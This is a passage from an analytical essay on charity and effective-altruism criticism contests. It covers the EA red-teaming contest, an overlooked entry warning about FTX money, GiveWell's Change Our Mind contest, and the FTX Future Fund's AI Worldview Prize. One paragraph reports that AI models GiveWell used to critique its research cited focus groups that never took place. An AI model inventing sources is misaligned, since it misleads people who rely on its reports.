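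The judge also thought that "Bad Omens in Current Community Building", which narrowly missed a prize, should have won one. Its author had met EA's recruiters, decided against joining, and explained how their methods put people off. Another judge recommended it too, along with three other entries that had not won prizes, including one about EA's financial dependence on Sam Bankman-Fried. According to "technicalities", the best criticism never reached the panel because it would have been unseemly for its author to win.

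Another judge, who described themselves as left-leaning and not a consequentialist (someone who judges actions by their results), had read far fewer entries. They had doubted that the contest would attract thoughtful criticism of the movement's foundations, and they broadly agreed with Mowshowitz. They were pleasantly surprised by the philosophy, especially Gloor's essay, which they thought would change readers' idea of doing good if taken seriously. They also wanted well-informed socialist or anarchist critiques in terms that effective altruists could appreciate, but found hardly any. The movement's loudest online critics hadn't entered, and the judge asked why anyone would help to improve something they think should disappear.

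One entry did take up the political complaints, and this judge thought it deserved at least $5,000. *Red-teaming contest: demographics and power structures in EA* (2022) examined the common accusations that the movement draws on too narrow a group of people and that its power structures resemble those of colonialism. It tested both on three cases from global health and development, including GiveWell's moral weights, the figures used to decide how much extra income is worth as much as a child's life. GiveWell had paid for a study in 2019 of what people in the countries concerned would prefer. The entry argued that GiveWell's processes still limited the autonomy of the people it was trying to help, and recommended sharing such decisions more widely.

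The entry was a fundamental critique of GiveWell's right to decide, and it won nothing. This counts against the contest less than it seems to. One judge admired the entry, but one judge's view can't stand in for that of informed outsiders. The authors also thought that the effect on GiveWell's impact was fairly small. They called their discussion of power ideological and didn't estimate what difference the issue made to the good that GiveWell does. The contest defined importance as importance for the movement's ability to do the most good, and the authors had given the judges little reason to expect much by that measure. But someone who thinks the people affected should decide for themselves needn't accept that measure, and its use in the rules may have hurt the entry's chances.

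This judge quoted Nielsen's suggestion of a second panel of EA's opponents, and would have framed the contest differently to attract other critics. But they finished more optimistic about the format and its incentives than at the start.

### Do fundamental critiques just take longer?

The judge who read 170 entries thought that fundamental criticism takes about three years to work, by which time readers have forgotten the essay. The judge offered this as an explanation to anyone disappointed by the winners, and advised them to "just wait". The judge conceded that the panel's weakness was also to blame, but claimed that it mattered less.

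This argument has some merit. The judge's favourite example was a 2012 debate between some Marxists and 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, after which the two sides ended up closer than anyone expected. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, once thought critics should focus on the community because the core ideas were solid, but later changed his mind. Most people can think of a book they resisted at first and agreed with years later.

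This explanation doesn't fit the contest well. If readers don't remember a critique, they can't tell whether it is a deep argument that is slowly working or a bad one that never will. The judge's other observations don't fit the explanation well either. Some of the criticisms had been around since 2011. One was that effective altruists underestimate how uncertain their choice of causes is. In the judge's view this had always been true, yet hardly anyone in the movement except a few academics acted as though they knew it. Three years should have been more than enough for the criticism to take effect. Nielsen's essay was as fundamental as any of the winners, and judges were using its vocabulary within weeks.

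If the judges' explanation is right, they weren't acting in bad faith, because they couldn't reward an effect they hadn't yet felt. But the contest's critics would also be right about much of what they said. A panel that decides within a month would miss the deepest challenges, however honest it is, and choosing more open-minded judges wouldn't help.

If good criticism takes years to work, a contest could reward old essays that readers now recognise as having changed them. The 2022 rules excluded older work, and the organisers disqualified about 45 entries, usually for being too old. The older entries were the only ones whose slow effects anyone could have observed.

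The three years ended in autumn 2025, so the judges could now reread the entries and say which ones had changed their thinking. Their answers would be hard to interpret, because FTX collapsed the month after the results came out, and most of the judges learned something about the movement from the collapse rather than from the entries.

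## The entry that questioned the contest's own funder

On 31 August 2022, a day before the contest's deadline, a writer using the pen name Sven Rone published *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest* (2022) on Medium and submitted it through the contest's entry form. The essay was about Sam Bankman-Fried, whose Future Fund was paying for the prizes, and it won nothing. His company FTX went bankrupt about six weeks after the organisers announced the winners, and readers began to ask whether the essay had lost because he was funding the contest.

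### What Rone argued

Rone argued that a movement that relies on a few very rich donors has a reason to adopt opinions that suit them. Bankman-Fried had pledged to eventually give his whole fortune to EA causes. As his business grew, the movement gained money and prestige, and it risked losing both if his reputation suffered. People in EA therefore had an incentive to defend him against outsiders and to play down criticism from within the movement. Some might censor themselves without noticing.

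Rone's main example was 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation, which had covered Bankman-Fried very favourably and presented him as a model of "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate the income). Rone anticipated the objection that 80,000 Hours had been open about his donations, but argued that it had treated them only as a reason to admire him. Rone had never seen it warn readers that the donations might affect its judgement of him or of cryptocurrency.

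The argument also applied to the contest. The only safeguards Rone could find against conflicts of interest in EA were its internal forums and its invitations to criticism, and Rone thought these far from sufficient. In a disclaimer, Rone reported no ties to the movement and no funding for the essay, but admitted that hoping to win was an incentive not to antagonise the jury. Rone had tried not to water down the thesis "too much". This is only one entrant's account, but Rone gave it before anyone knew that the essay would matter.

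Rone's essay remarks that the movement would suffer if Bankman-Fried were ever involved in an ethical or legal scandal, but it didn't predict fraud or give evidence that a scandal was coming. Rone thought it almost secondary whether the incentives had any effect, because the main problem was that nobody was keeping them in check. After the bankruptcy, government investigators looked into whether FTX had lent its customers' money to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, to cover bad investments, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018* (2022). Bankman-Fried's control of both companies was also a conflict of interest, but not the one Rone had written about.

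On 11 November, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) told grantees in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. In the comments, Czynski wrote that Rone's criticism had little to do with what went wrong, because conflicts of interest were not the problem. This seems right about the missing deposits but wrong about why so few people in EA had asked questions. Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone had accepted a Future Fund grant, wrote in the same comments that he regretted hesitating to speak out about Bankman-Fried. He thought that taking the money had done damage mainly by making people like him less comfortable criticising FTX. This is very close to the mechanism Rone described, although Habryka had warned many colleagues privately.

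### How judges and readers received it

Bruce Tsai, one of the two judges who had done the most scoring, recommended Rone's essay in the comments when the organisers announced the winners at the start of October. Tsai was unsure about including it and didn't agree with all of its specific claims, but thought it highlighted an important risk in getting so much money from so few sources, one that might extend beyond Bankman-Fried and cryptocurrency. Tsai also recommended it because it didn't seem to be on the EA Forum already.

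Calling the essay a near miss may be too strong, because Tsai recommended both entries considered for a prize and entries merely worth highlighting, without saying which this was. In a November comment on the resignation of Beckstead and colleagues, Tsai recalled scoring the essay "reasonably highly" but no longer felt able to judge fairly whether it had deserved a prize. Tsai also admitted to a limited understanding of the crypto business and almost no idea that things would turn out as they did.

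Another reader came closer to identifying the trouble at FTX without entering the contest. Stuart Buck commented below the list of winners that he wished somebody had written about the movement's lack of interest in where Bankman-Fried's wealth came from, and someone replied with a link to Rone's essay. Buck then posted a harsher comment about FTX's ties to crypto firms with legal troubles, and about its compliance officer, whom a news article had linked to a cheating scandal in online poker. He later deleted this comment, out of what he called a bit of cowardice, and recalled that readers had downvoted it a lot. That may be an exaggeration, because another user found in November that it had a score of plus 6 from nine votes, although some of the upvotes may have come after FTX collapsed.

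Within hours of the Future Fund resignations, Greg Colbourn wrote that Rone should have won a prize for *The Effective Altruism movement is not above conflicts of interest*. Lizka Vaintrob replied that the judges had evaluated the essay. It did not have its own post on the EA Forum until late 2022, when a reader shared excerpts. In the thread that led to that post, one person suggested a "forecaster of the year" prize for any entrant who had foreseen FTX's collapse. Another was wary of rewarding every post that mentioned FTX, however inaccurate.

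### Did it lose because of who paid?

The suspicion is reasonable, since the Future Fund was also a major donor to CEA, where several of the judges worked. Danny Donabedi, another commenter on the resignations, thought the public-relations risk of promoting dissent had kept Rone from getting even an honourable mention, but gave no evidence of what the judges had discussed. A reader of *Criticism of EA Criticism Contest* complained more broadly that the top prizes had gone to long, well-formatted essays with incremental suggestions, while the contest ignored "the one guy vaguely gesturing at the actual problem". "Ignored" isn't quite fair, given Tsai's recommendation.

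Comparing Rone's entry with one of the winners gives the suspicion some support. Kulveit won $1,000 for a list of ways money can do harm, even though the judges complained that it relied on "stylized examples" and didn't explain how some of the problems could become real. Rone discussed a real donor and a real organisation, and won nothing. The judges may have been willing to discuss the dangers of money only if nobody named the donor. Or they may have liked the breadth of Kulveit's list and wanted evidence from Rone that the donations had distorted anything.

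However, the panel had rewarded critiques of CEA and of Open Philanthropy, an even bigger donor to CEA, which is evidence against the judges protecting funders in general. They may have been more protective of the funder paying for the contest, but one of them drew attention to Rone's essay directly below the official results.

Most entries also lost, including about half of the finalists. We can learn little from a single loss, as some invented numbers show. Suppose this essay had a 50 percent chance of winning a prize from an honest panel and a 10 percent chance from a panel protecting its funder. Its chance of losing would be 50 percent with the honest panel and 90 percent with the biased one, so a loss would multiply the odds of bias by 1.8. Someone who had put the chance of bias at 20 percent should raise it to about 31 percent. If the essay had only a 10 percent chance with an honest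 panel, we would learn almost nothing from the loss.

Even this calculation is too generous, because readers found the essay by searching some 310 losing entries for one about FTX after they knew that FTX had failed. If the scandal of 2022 had been about something else, they would have found a different neglected essay. A fair count would include all the entries that warned of dangers that never materialised, and nobody went back to ask why those had lost.

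### Other reasons it might have lost

The judges may simply have found the essay less useful than others. Rone wanted the movement to acknowledge its conflicts of interest, study how they arise and build safeguards, but said little about what the safeguards should be, and the rules favoured concrete solutions. After the essay was reposted, one commenter objected that almost any source of money brings conflicts. Governments attach their own interests to the money they give, and relying on many small donors pushes a charity towards whatever looks good to them. Rone had acknowledged a trade-off between raising more money and avoiding conflicts, but only urged the movement to think hard about it.

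Disputed claims are another possible reason. Tsai didn't specify which claims seemed wrong, but several were open to dispute. For example, Rone described cryptocurrency as a political project to replace existing monetary institutions, and asserted that EA didn't see conflicts of interest as a real risk to itself. A judge could reject either claim and still worry about dependence on one donor.

Lack of novelty is a weaker explanation, because Tsai counted novelty in the essay's favour. Other judges may have disagreed, since at least two earlier Forum posts had raised related concerns.

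The judges very probably knew where the prize money came from, because Vaintrob and colleagues had named the Future Fund's regranting programme when they announced the contest. If the judges hadn't known, the money couldn't have influenced them. It is more plausible that they didn't know much about crypto. A judge who didn't know how exchanges can fail would have had little reason to treat this donor as riskier than any other.

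However, these explanations don't rule out the influence of money. Rone argued that donations can shape people's judgement without their noticing, and a judge who admired Bankman-Fried might sincerely have thought the essay overstated its case. Asking the judges about their motives therefore wouldn't show whether money had influenced them.

The judges' original scores and comments would be more useful, along with a list of which judges depended on FTX money. If those judges scored this essay much lower than the other judges did, but agreed with them about critiques of Open Philanthropy, their dependence on FTX would be the most likely explanation. However, as few as two judges may have scored the essay, so the sample might be very small. Another test would be to have new readers score a disguised version, about an oil billionaire and an environmental charity, mixed in with some of the $1,000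 winners. If they ranked it below those winners, its quality would be enough to explain why it lost.

### The warnings that leaders already had

People with much better information than Rone had warned the movement's leaders years earlier. In April 2018, managers at Alameda offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he would resign as chief executive. He refused, and they left along with roughly half the firm's 30 employees. At least three people warned Will MacAskill about him in 2018 and 2019, according to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* (2023). Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky also received warnings. The complaints included lying, relationships with subordinates and a refusal to adopt standard business practices.

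Sources told TIME that the leaders had played these concerns down or treated them as an ordinary start-up quarrel. MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer detailed questions during an independent investigation, and Karnofsky didn't respond, so the account comes mostly from the people who gave the warnings and others who heard about them. Bankman-Fried left CEA's board in 2019, and CEA didn't explain why. By 2022 Beckstead was running the Future Fund for him.

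Treating these warnings as predictions of the fraud would be another case of hindsight. Nobody who gave them reported a specific crime or expected anything on this scale, and prosecutors dated the start of the fraud to 2019, after the managers had left. In *Some Comments on the Recent FTX TIME Article*, a former Alameda employee pointed out that staff who quit before FTX existed couldn't have known first-hand about its improper relationship with Alameda. They did know about Bankman-Fried's character. Professional investors, including a provincial pension fund, also put money into FTX without discovering the problem.

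A prize for Rone would probably have changed very little. It would have come weeks before the bankruptcy, when the Future Fund had already given away most of what it ever would. Leaders had discounted first-hand reports from their own colleagues, so they were unlikely to act on a pseudonymous stranger's argument about incentives.

The contest was also badly suited to collecting what the former Alameda staff knew. The organisers' warning against criticising individuals was sensible for a debate about ideas, but it would discourage anyone who wanted to report a dishonest employer. Entrants could submit privately, but might still have worried that the judges would recognise them. One early employee told TIME that Bankman-Fried's standing in the movement had discouraged people from speaking out, particularly those who hoped to work in it later.

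After the collapse, one of the judges argued that community members had identified the relevant problems, but that the movement had no good way to act on them. People could raise an issue and then had to trust the organisations and their leaders to deal with it. Another commenter thought the contest could never have exposed the movement's real problems, and that at best it might be worth $100,000 to get clearer accounts of criticisms the community already knew how to accept. A third asked whether it had been anyone's job to decide what should change because of the entries.

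## GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest: narrow questions and measurable changes

GiveWell made a researcher responsible for deciding what should change in response to the entries. After the Change Our Mind Contest closed on 31 October 2022, the researcher read all 49 eligible entries, split them into 100 separate suggestions, and used a dashboard to track which ones needed more work and how urgently. GiveWell could do this because it had asked about mistakes in its cost-effectiveness spreadsheets, a narrower question than the organisers of the EA contest had asked.

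### The rules and the prizes

Entrants had to find an empirical, mathematical or logical problem in an existing GiveWell analysis, and fixing it had to change a programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by roughly 10 percent or more. GiveWell steered entrants towards six programmes: seasonal malaria drugs for children, bed nets, vitamin A supplements, cash payments to encourage vaccination, deworming, and chlorination of drinking water. Proposals for new programmes and arguments from intuition alone were ineligible. Almost any adult could enter, except GiveWell's employees and their relatives and housemates.

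The judges were two GiveWell researchers who worked on these analyses. Unlike the EA contest's organisers, GiveWell published weights for its criteria: 30 percent for the likelihood of affecting its funding decisions, 20 for the importance of the issue, 20 for the overall impression, and 15 each for clarity and accuracy. The most heavily weighted criterion therefore required the judges to predict what their own employer would do.

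The legal terms also barred any entry that "disparages or injures the reputation or goodwill of GiveWell". Taken literally, this could exclude a critique showing that GiveWell had wasted a lot of money. The clause is probably boilerplate, since it appears in a list with libel and pornography, and GiveWell's example of a strong entry was the Happier Lives Institute's critique of its deworming estimate. Still, it gave critics who read the terms a reason to be polite, and those who hoped for a job had another, because GiveWell told entrants that it might invite the best of them to apply.

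GiveWell had promised at least one prize each of $20,000, $10,000 and $5,000, but gave two first prizes of $20,000, eight honourable mentions of $5,000, and $500 to each of the other 39 entries. It also paid $20,000 for the Happier Lives Institute's deworming critique, which had helped to inspire the contest. *GiveWell’s Change Our Mind contest, cost-effectiveness, and water quality interventions* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, argues that improving GiveWell's choices by even a fraction of a percent would justify generous prizes. In total, GiveWell paid $119,500, less than 0.2 percent of what it had granted to a single water programme that January.

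The EA contest's judges had paid far more for Alex Bates's posts than for the deworming critique, but GiveWell paid more for the deworming critique, which had a larger effect on its funding. It gave the deworming critics $20,000 and gave Bates $5,000 for the review of its model. The comparison is rough, because the deworming payment was outside the competition and GiveWell cared most about effects on funding. But it counts against the idea that a criticised party always prefers the milder critique.

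### Deworming: from 60 percent to 10

GiveWell's case for deworming depends mainly on a randomised trial in Kenya. Researchers traced children who had received deworming pills and compared their incomes with those of a control group about 10, 15 and 20 years later. GiveWell averaged the three surveys and assumed the income gain stayed constant over 40 years of work. The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* calculated that the gain shrank by about 12 percent a year, which would make the total economic benefit 60 percent smaller.

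GiveWell agreed that it should consider a decline but thought the critics had started it from too low a value, because if the gains fall over time, the early ones must be larger than the average. In February 2023 McGuire, Dupret and Plant added a note to their critique accepting a higher starting value as reasonable, which lowered the expected cut to between 10 and 30 percent.

Cohen (2023), in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, settled on 10 percent. GiveWell already doubted the trial's results, because nobody had replicated them and an income gain of about 10 percent from pills seemed implausibly large. It had initially expected a gain of 1 percent, and raised that only to about 1.4 percent after considering the pooled result. Cohen did the same for each survey separately.

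| Years after treatment | Measured effect on log income | Share of the effect GiveWell credits | Resulting income gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.234 | 7% | about 1.6% |
| 15 | 0.185 | 8% | about 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.066 | 19% | about 1.3% |

The measured effect falls by almost three quarters in ten years, but GiveWell's adjusted effect hardly falls, because its sceptical adjustment moves all three figures towards 1 percent. Extending this smaller decline over a working life reduced the estimated value of deworming by about 19 percent. Cohen then gave equal weight to the possibility that there was no real decline and the surveys were just imprecise, which roughly halved the reduction.

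There were reasons to doubt the decline. A quarter of the participants were still in school during the first of these surveys, and the researchers started counting farm profits only in the second. Cohen also looked at ten other long-term studies of childhood interventions or conditions. Three suggested falling effects, two rising effects, and five were mixed. But Cohen called the choice of equal weights highly subjective, and someone convinced the decline was real would have made the full 19 percent cut.

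McGuire commented that the update clearly improved GiveWell's analysis, although he thought more research on what to expect from such programmes would probably change the answer again. GiveWell had therefore accepted the critics' principle but not most of the adjustment they argued for. It had forecast $2 million to $8 million in affected funding alongside a cut of 10 to 30 percent, so the true amount was probably near $2 million.

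### Water: an error outside the spreadsheet

Matthew Romer and Paul Romer Present won a first prize for examining GiveWell's estimates for water chlorination programmes. One of these was Dispensers for Safe Water, in which the charity Evidence Action installs tanks of chlorine beside village water points. They calculated that their corrections lowered the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by 23 percent. GiveWell expected to change its estimate by very roughly 5 to 10 percent.

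*The winners of the Change Our Mind Contest* (Arjmand, 2022) explained the difference point by point. GiveWell conceded that it had reduced the value of future benefits in its vaccination analysis but not in this one, and that it had probably made a small error in estimating how its grants affect other funders. But it refused to add a Kenyan study that had found a very large fall in child deaths. The entrants had cited standard guidance that leaving studies out because of their results can bias a review. Arjmand replied that practical funding decisions might not need such strict rules, and that the study's result was implausible even at the low end of its margin of error.

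Neither side knew that the estimate had a much bigger problem, which was that it overstated how many people used the dispensers. Evidence Action's staff measured chlorine by matching the colour of a water sample to a colour wheel, and they could judge the match too favourably. In late 2024 Evidence Action compared its routine monitoring with a full census of 69 Kenyan villages, and concluded that about 40 percent fewer people in Kenya were using the dispensers than it had believed. GiveWell's *Lookback*, published in September 2025, lowered the estimate for the whole $65 million grant from 7 times as cost-effective as giving people cash to 5 times.

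An independent survey that GiveWell commissioned in Uganda and Malawi then indicated that roughly 2 million people were using dispensers, not 5 million, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, recorded in February 2026. GiveWell decided not to renew its support in either country.

A contest to critique spreadsheets was unlikely to catch this. Entrants could bring new evidence, but a $20,000 prize wouldn't pay for a survey of rural households in several countries. GiveWell later spent $900,000 on outside surveys of Evidence Action's water programmes.

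### Haber and the trouble with picking the highest number

Noah Haber won the other first prize for a criticism that applied to all of GiveWell's estimates. Like Bates, Haber objected to GiveWell's reliance on best guesses and showed how it could lead to the wrong grants. Choosing the highest guesses favours programmes with poor evidence, a problem known as the optimizer's curse.

Suppose a funder must choose between two programmes. Programme A is 10 times as good as cash, and the evidence is so good that the funder's estimate is exactly 10. Programme B is 8 times as good, but the evidence is poor, so the estimate is equally likely to be 4 or 12. B's estimate is right on average, but whenever it comes out at 12, the funder picks B, expects 12 and gets 8. Over many such choices, the funder expects 11 on average but gets 9. Always picking A would have given it 10.

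More candidates make this worse. With three programmes like B, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will be estimated at 12. On average, the funder expects 11.75 but gets 8.25.

Haber recommended simulating the range of plausible results for each programme and ranking programmes by a figure near the bottom of the range, such as the 20th percentile. In the example, the funder might subtract 4 from any estimate for B, so an estimate of 12 would become 8 and A would always rank above B.

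GiveWell replied in full a year later, in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023). Its researchers argued that they already mostly avoided the curse by marking down doubtful evidence before putting it into a model, so a second penalty would overcorrect. If the funder in the example has already marked B's 12 down to 8, subtracting another 4 would leave B at 4, and the funder would reject it for a programme worth only 6.

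GiveWell therefore kept ranking programmes by its best guesses, but agreed to publish ranges for the key figures and to run simple simulations for its top charities. For a bed net campaign in Uganda, its best guess was 18 times as cost-effective as giving cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27. It didn't expect these changes to shift its grants much. It admitted that it would probably never know whether Haber's method was better, because nobody observes a programme's true cost-effectiveness.

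The reply included some self-criticism. To account for insecticide resistance, GiveWell had lowered its estimate of bed nets' effectiveness by 59 percent in Chad but by only 14 percent in neighbouring Nigeria. It thought most of this difference was noise in the test results, and that it might have sent too little money to Chad. It was more comfortable with its figures for deaths from each disease, because they came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), whose statistical models were supposed to have smoothed out the noise already, but it planned to look at them again.

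### What later checks found

IHME's figures needed much more checking. In 2023 GiveWell's staff red-teamed its four top charities and found four mistakes and ten areas that needed more work. One of the mistakes was relying on a single source for disease figures. GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, published in December 2025, estimates how the whole exercise affected grants in 2024. Out of about $340 million, it led GiveWell to make roughly $37 million in grants that it otherwise wouldn't have made, and to hold back about $20 million that it would have granted. Most of this came from comparing IHME's figures with other sources. For example, GiveWell sent more than $29 million to malaria programmes in Chad after finding that IHME had greatly underestimated malaria there.

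These sums are far larger than any that GiveWell has linked to a contest entry. Its staff had advantages that entrants lacked, including time and access to colleagues, but another of the four mistakes was talking too little to outside experts. In 2024 they spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits, up from 60 the year before.

The red team also showed why a large correction may not change any grants. GiveWell had assumed that 5 to 10 percent of people would have nets without its campaigns, but came to believe that about 25 to 30 percent of young children would be using nets from elsewhere. This lowered its estimate of the campaigns' cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 percent, about twice the contest's threshold, but GiveWell didn't change any grants. If it estimates that a programme is 18 times as cost-effective as cash and will fund anything above 10 times, a critic has to lower the estimate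 by more than 44 percent to affect the decision.

This makes GiveWell's December 2022 forecast look fairly safe. GiveWell predicted that the entries might shift money between programmes but were unlikely to add or remove a recommended charity. The four top charities its staff examined in 2023 were the same four it had at the time of the contest.

Some entries led to a lot of work but no change. Akash Kulgod won $5,000 for arguing that GiveWell overrated a programme that added iron to wheat flour in India, which it had funded with about $9.5 million. His arguments implied that the programme was 4 times as good as giving cash, while GiveWell's estimate was 9 times. His most important argument concerned the definition of anaemia. The World Health Organization had based its haemoglobin thresholds mainly on white populations in North America and Europe, and an Indian study proposed lower ones.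 Under the lower thresholds, 25 percent of Indians under 20 would count as anaemic instead of 44 percent.

In *A response to a Change Our Mind Contest entry on iron fortification*, Martin (2023) reported that GiveWell had consulted three experts and decided not to change its estimate. One expert suspected that the Indian study had included people whose haemoglobin was low because of illness. Martin added that lower thresholds might mostly reclassify mild cases, which make up nearly half of all cases but only 5 percent of the disability from anaemia. These are good reasons, but Kulgod couldn't easily question an anonymous expert. Martin also conceded that GiveWell might change its view if it spoke to the study's researchers.

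In *Review of GiveWell Iron CEA*, Engle-Stone (2024) answered GiveWell's questions about its iron model, including whether it allowed enough for inflammation caused by infections, which Kulgod had also raised. In September 2024, GiveWell made a grant for fortified rice in India that it estimated to be 11 times as cost-effective as cash transfers (GiveWell, *Nutrition International*, 2024). Its staff then red-teamed their iron grants, flagged concerns about how they measured the burden of anaemia, and promised to report on their progress in 2026 (GiveWell, *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking*).

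GiveWell has also tried AI models as a much cheaper source of criticism. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes how its staff used them to criticise its research in six areas between May and September 2025. Staff found about 15 percent of the critiques useful, and thought the share had risen to around 30 percent by December. Each report took about 75 minutes of staff time. One critique was that free chlorine might make officials less willing to build piped water systems. The focus groups it cited had never taken place, but GiveWell still thought the concern was plausible. The models GiveWell tested are now well behind the best available, so these success rates are probably out of date.

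Other organisations have examined GiveWell independently of any contest. SoGive's *Economic losers* draws on about 200 hours of research on deworming. It lowers SoGive's estimate of deworming's cost-effectiveness to between 6 and 10 times that of giving cash, mainly because dewormed workers who earn more may do so partly at the expense of others competing for the same jobs. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, reviewed GiveWell in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025) and continued to recommend its funds. GiveWell has invited paid outside feedback again on a smaller scale, with a $3,500 prize for comments on its grant forecasts in Metaculus' *Forecast With GiveWell*.

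### The questions that were missing

Michael Plant, one of the deworming critics, was pleased that GiveWell was holding the contest but disappointed by its scope. He thought it was asking people "not to try to change your mind, but rather to check your working". His institute wanted GiveWell to measure benefits by how people rate their own lives, and had estimated that therapy for depression was about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers. GiveWell replied that narrow critiques were easier to compare, and that broader ones would come too late to influence its year-end grants. GiveWell had stated this limit in advance, as Scott Alexander thought a pastor could, although the contest's name suggested a broader scope.

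The contest's scope was a little wider than Plant feared. Two of the eight honourable mentions went to critiques of GiveWell's moral weights, though he had guessed that the ban on "purely subjective" arguments would exclude debates about ethics. In one of these critiques, Trevor Woolley and Ethan Ligon argued that the weights undervalue giving money to the poor. Critics could challenge GiveWell's values if they showed how its numbers should change.

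Kevin Lacker, commenting on Arjmand's announcement of the winners, had hoped for deeper reflection and found two objections more worrying. One was that economic growth does more for health in the long run than charity does. The other was that health charities in badly governed countries help the people in power, who can cut their own health spending when foreigners pay for it.

A commenter, Jason, replied that the second objection was largely in scope, because GiveWell's models already include an adjustment for governments spending less, and an entrant could have argued that it was too small. Jason thought the general argument about growth was already well known, so a useful critic would have to find a specific programme that raises growth, show that donors could afford it, and estimate its costs and benefits. That would take far more than a $20,000 prize, and the contest's rules excluded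 new programmes anyway. NickLaing, who works in health care in Uganda, said he would gladly fund growth if he had reasonable confidence that a programme would work.

Jason's reply about governments deals with only the financial half of Lacker's objection. If a health ministry cuts its budget by a third of what a charity spends, GiveWell can subtract that. The possibility that charities help a dictator stay in power is much harder to quantify, and a critic who couldn't quantify it would have struggled to show a 10 percent change. Another commenter, Jack_S, argued that one charity's contribution to a regime's legitimacy must be tiny, since few regimes would be in danger even if every charity left. This is a reasonable answer for someone deciding whether to fund one more net campaign. But Lacker had been reading a book that opposed charities' work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in general,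 and he wanted supporters of such charities to respond to people who think the whole system does more harm than good.

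## The FTX Future Fund's AI prize and its outside jury

In September 2022, the same month that GiveWell invited corrections to its spreadsheets, the FTX Future Fund invited people to argue that one of its main causes was a mistake. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in the announcement of the AI Worldview Prize that the Fund's concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", that the Fund might need to focus on AI even more, or that it might be working on the wrong parts of the problem. They strongly suspected that at least one of these was true, and the answer would affect how they allocated hundreds of millions of dollars.

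The Future Fund also wanted to test prizes as a way of giving money away. Some people argued that experts could easily explain what was wrong with speculation about AI but didn't bother to. An offer of up to $1.5 million would help show whether that was true.

### The price list

The Fund offered prize money for changes to three probabilities about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as much as software able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less would.

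| Claim | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, loss of control of it will cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI will arrive by January 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

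An entrant would earn $500,000 for lowering the Fund's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 15 percent to 7 percent by convincing it that advanced AI would be easier to control than it had thought. Lowering the estimate below 3 percent would earn $1.5 million. If the estimate fell only to 8 percent, any payment would be up to the Fund.

Converting the percentages to odds shows how strong an argument each prize required. A 15 percent chance means odds of 15 to 85. To lower the estimate to 7 percent, an entrant had to divide those odds by about 2.3, and to lower it to 3 percent, by 5.7. To raise it to 35 percent, an entrant had to multiply the odds by 3, and to raise it to 75 percent, by 17. By this measure the sceptics had the easier job, as they did on the question about 2043, so the payment schedule didn't favour people who wanted the Fund to spend more on its favourite cause.

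The Fund offered $200,000 to anyone who agreed with it and wrote the new standard reference on one of the questions, and the same amount to anyone who wrote the standard critique of its position. It also promised $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 for each of the next three to ten, so it was committed to paying at least $195,000 even if no entry changed the Fund's mind by much.

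The probabilities were Beckstead's own, not necessarily those of his colleagues or the Fund's donors. Guy Raveh, a commenter on the announcement, found it odd to spend so much on changing one person's views when a funder could look for arguments that persuade many people. Others were willing to try but didn't know where to start. Habryka had begun a case for a higher risk of catastrophe, but expected that Beckstead had already read most of the arguments and disagreed for a reason Habryka couldn't guess. Beckstead pointed to a report by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and said that changing his view of its premises would probably change his conclusion.

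Nuño Sempere objected to the use of thresholds. If two essays together moved the Fund far enough, perhaps only the second would win, or neither. He wanted the Fund to pay in proportion to each change. The fine print partly addressed this by letting the Fund share credit between entries. It didn't address his separate worry that an entrant who knew facts pointing in both directions would have a reason to leave out those pointing one way.

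Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that large changes in a funder's beliefs are worth disproportionately more to it than small ones. Suppose a funder thinks AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and splits its money evenly between preparing for each. If an essay raises the chance of early arrival to 51 percent, the funder moves 1 percent of its money, and that money does about 1 percent more good. A ten-point change moves ten times as much money, and the gain per dollar moved is ten times as large, so the change is worth roughly 100 times as much. Sempere accepted that big changes might be much more valuable, but thought paying people to provide information was safer than paying them to change minds.

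### A jury that could overrule the Fund

Beckstead and colleagues were unusually frank in writing that entrants could reasonably doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit it if the spending turned out to be a mistake. They still wanted to judge the entries themselves, but they added an outside jury as a check.

Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company, would choose a jury of superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, to look for entrants who had won nothing but would have won if the jury had been running the contest. When the Fund had refused one of the two largest prizes, the jury could recommend an award of $200,000 or more to at most one entrant per question. It could also recommend extra awards the size of the smaller prizes. None of the other three contests let outsiders trigger a payment that the sponsor's judges had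 turned down.

The jury would have had much less power than the Fund, however. If the forecasters thought an entry deserved $1.5 million and the Fund disagreed, the entrant could count on only $200,000. Even that wasn't quite certain, because the fine print left "all prizes" to the Fund's final discretion, with no appeal. The Fund promised that the forecasters would reach their verdicts autonomously, so it presumably meant to honour them. But it also said it wouldn't explain individual refusals, so an entrant might never learn whether the Fund had found a flaw in the argument or had hardly read it.

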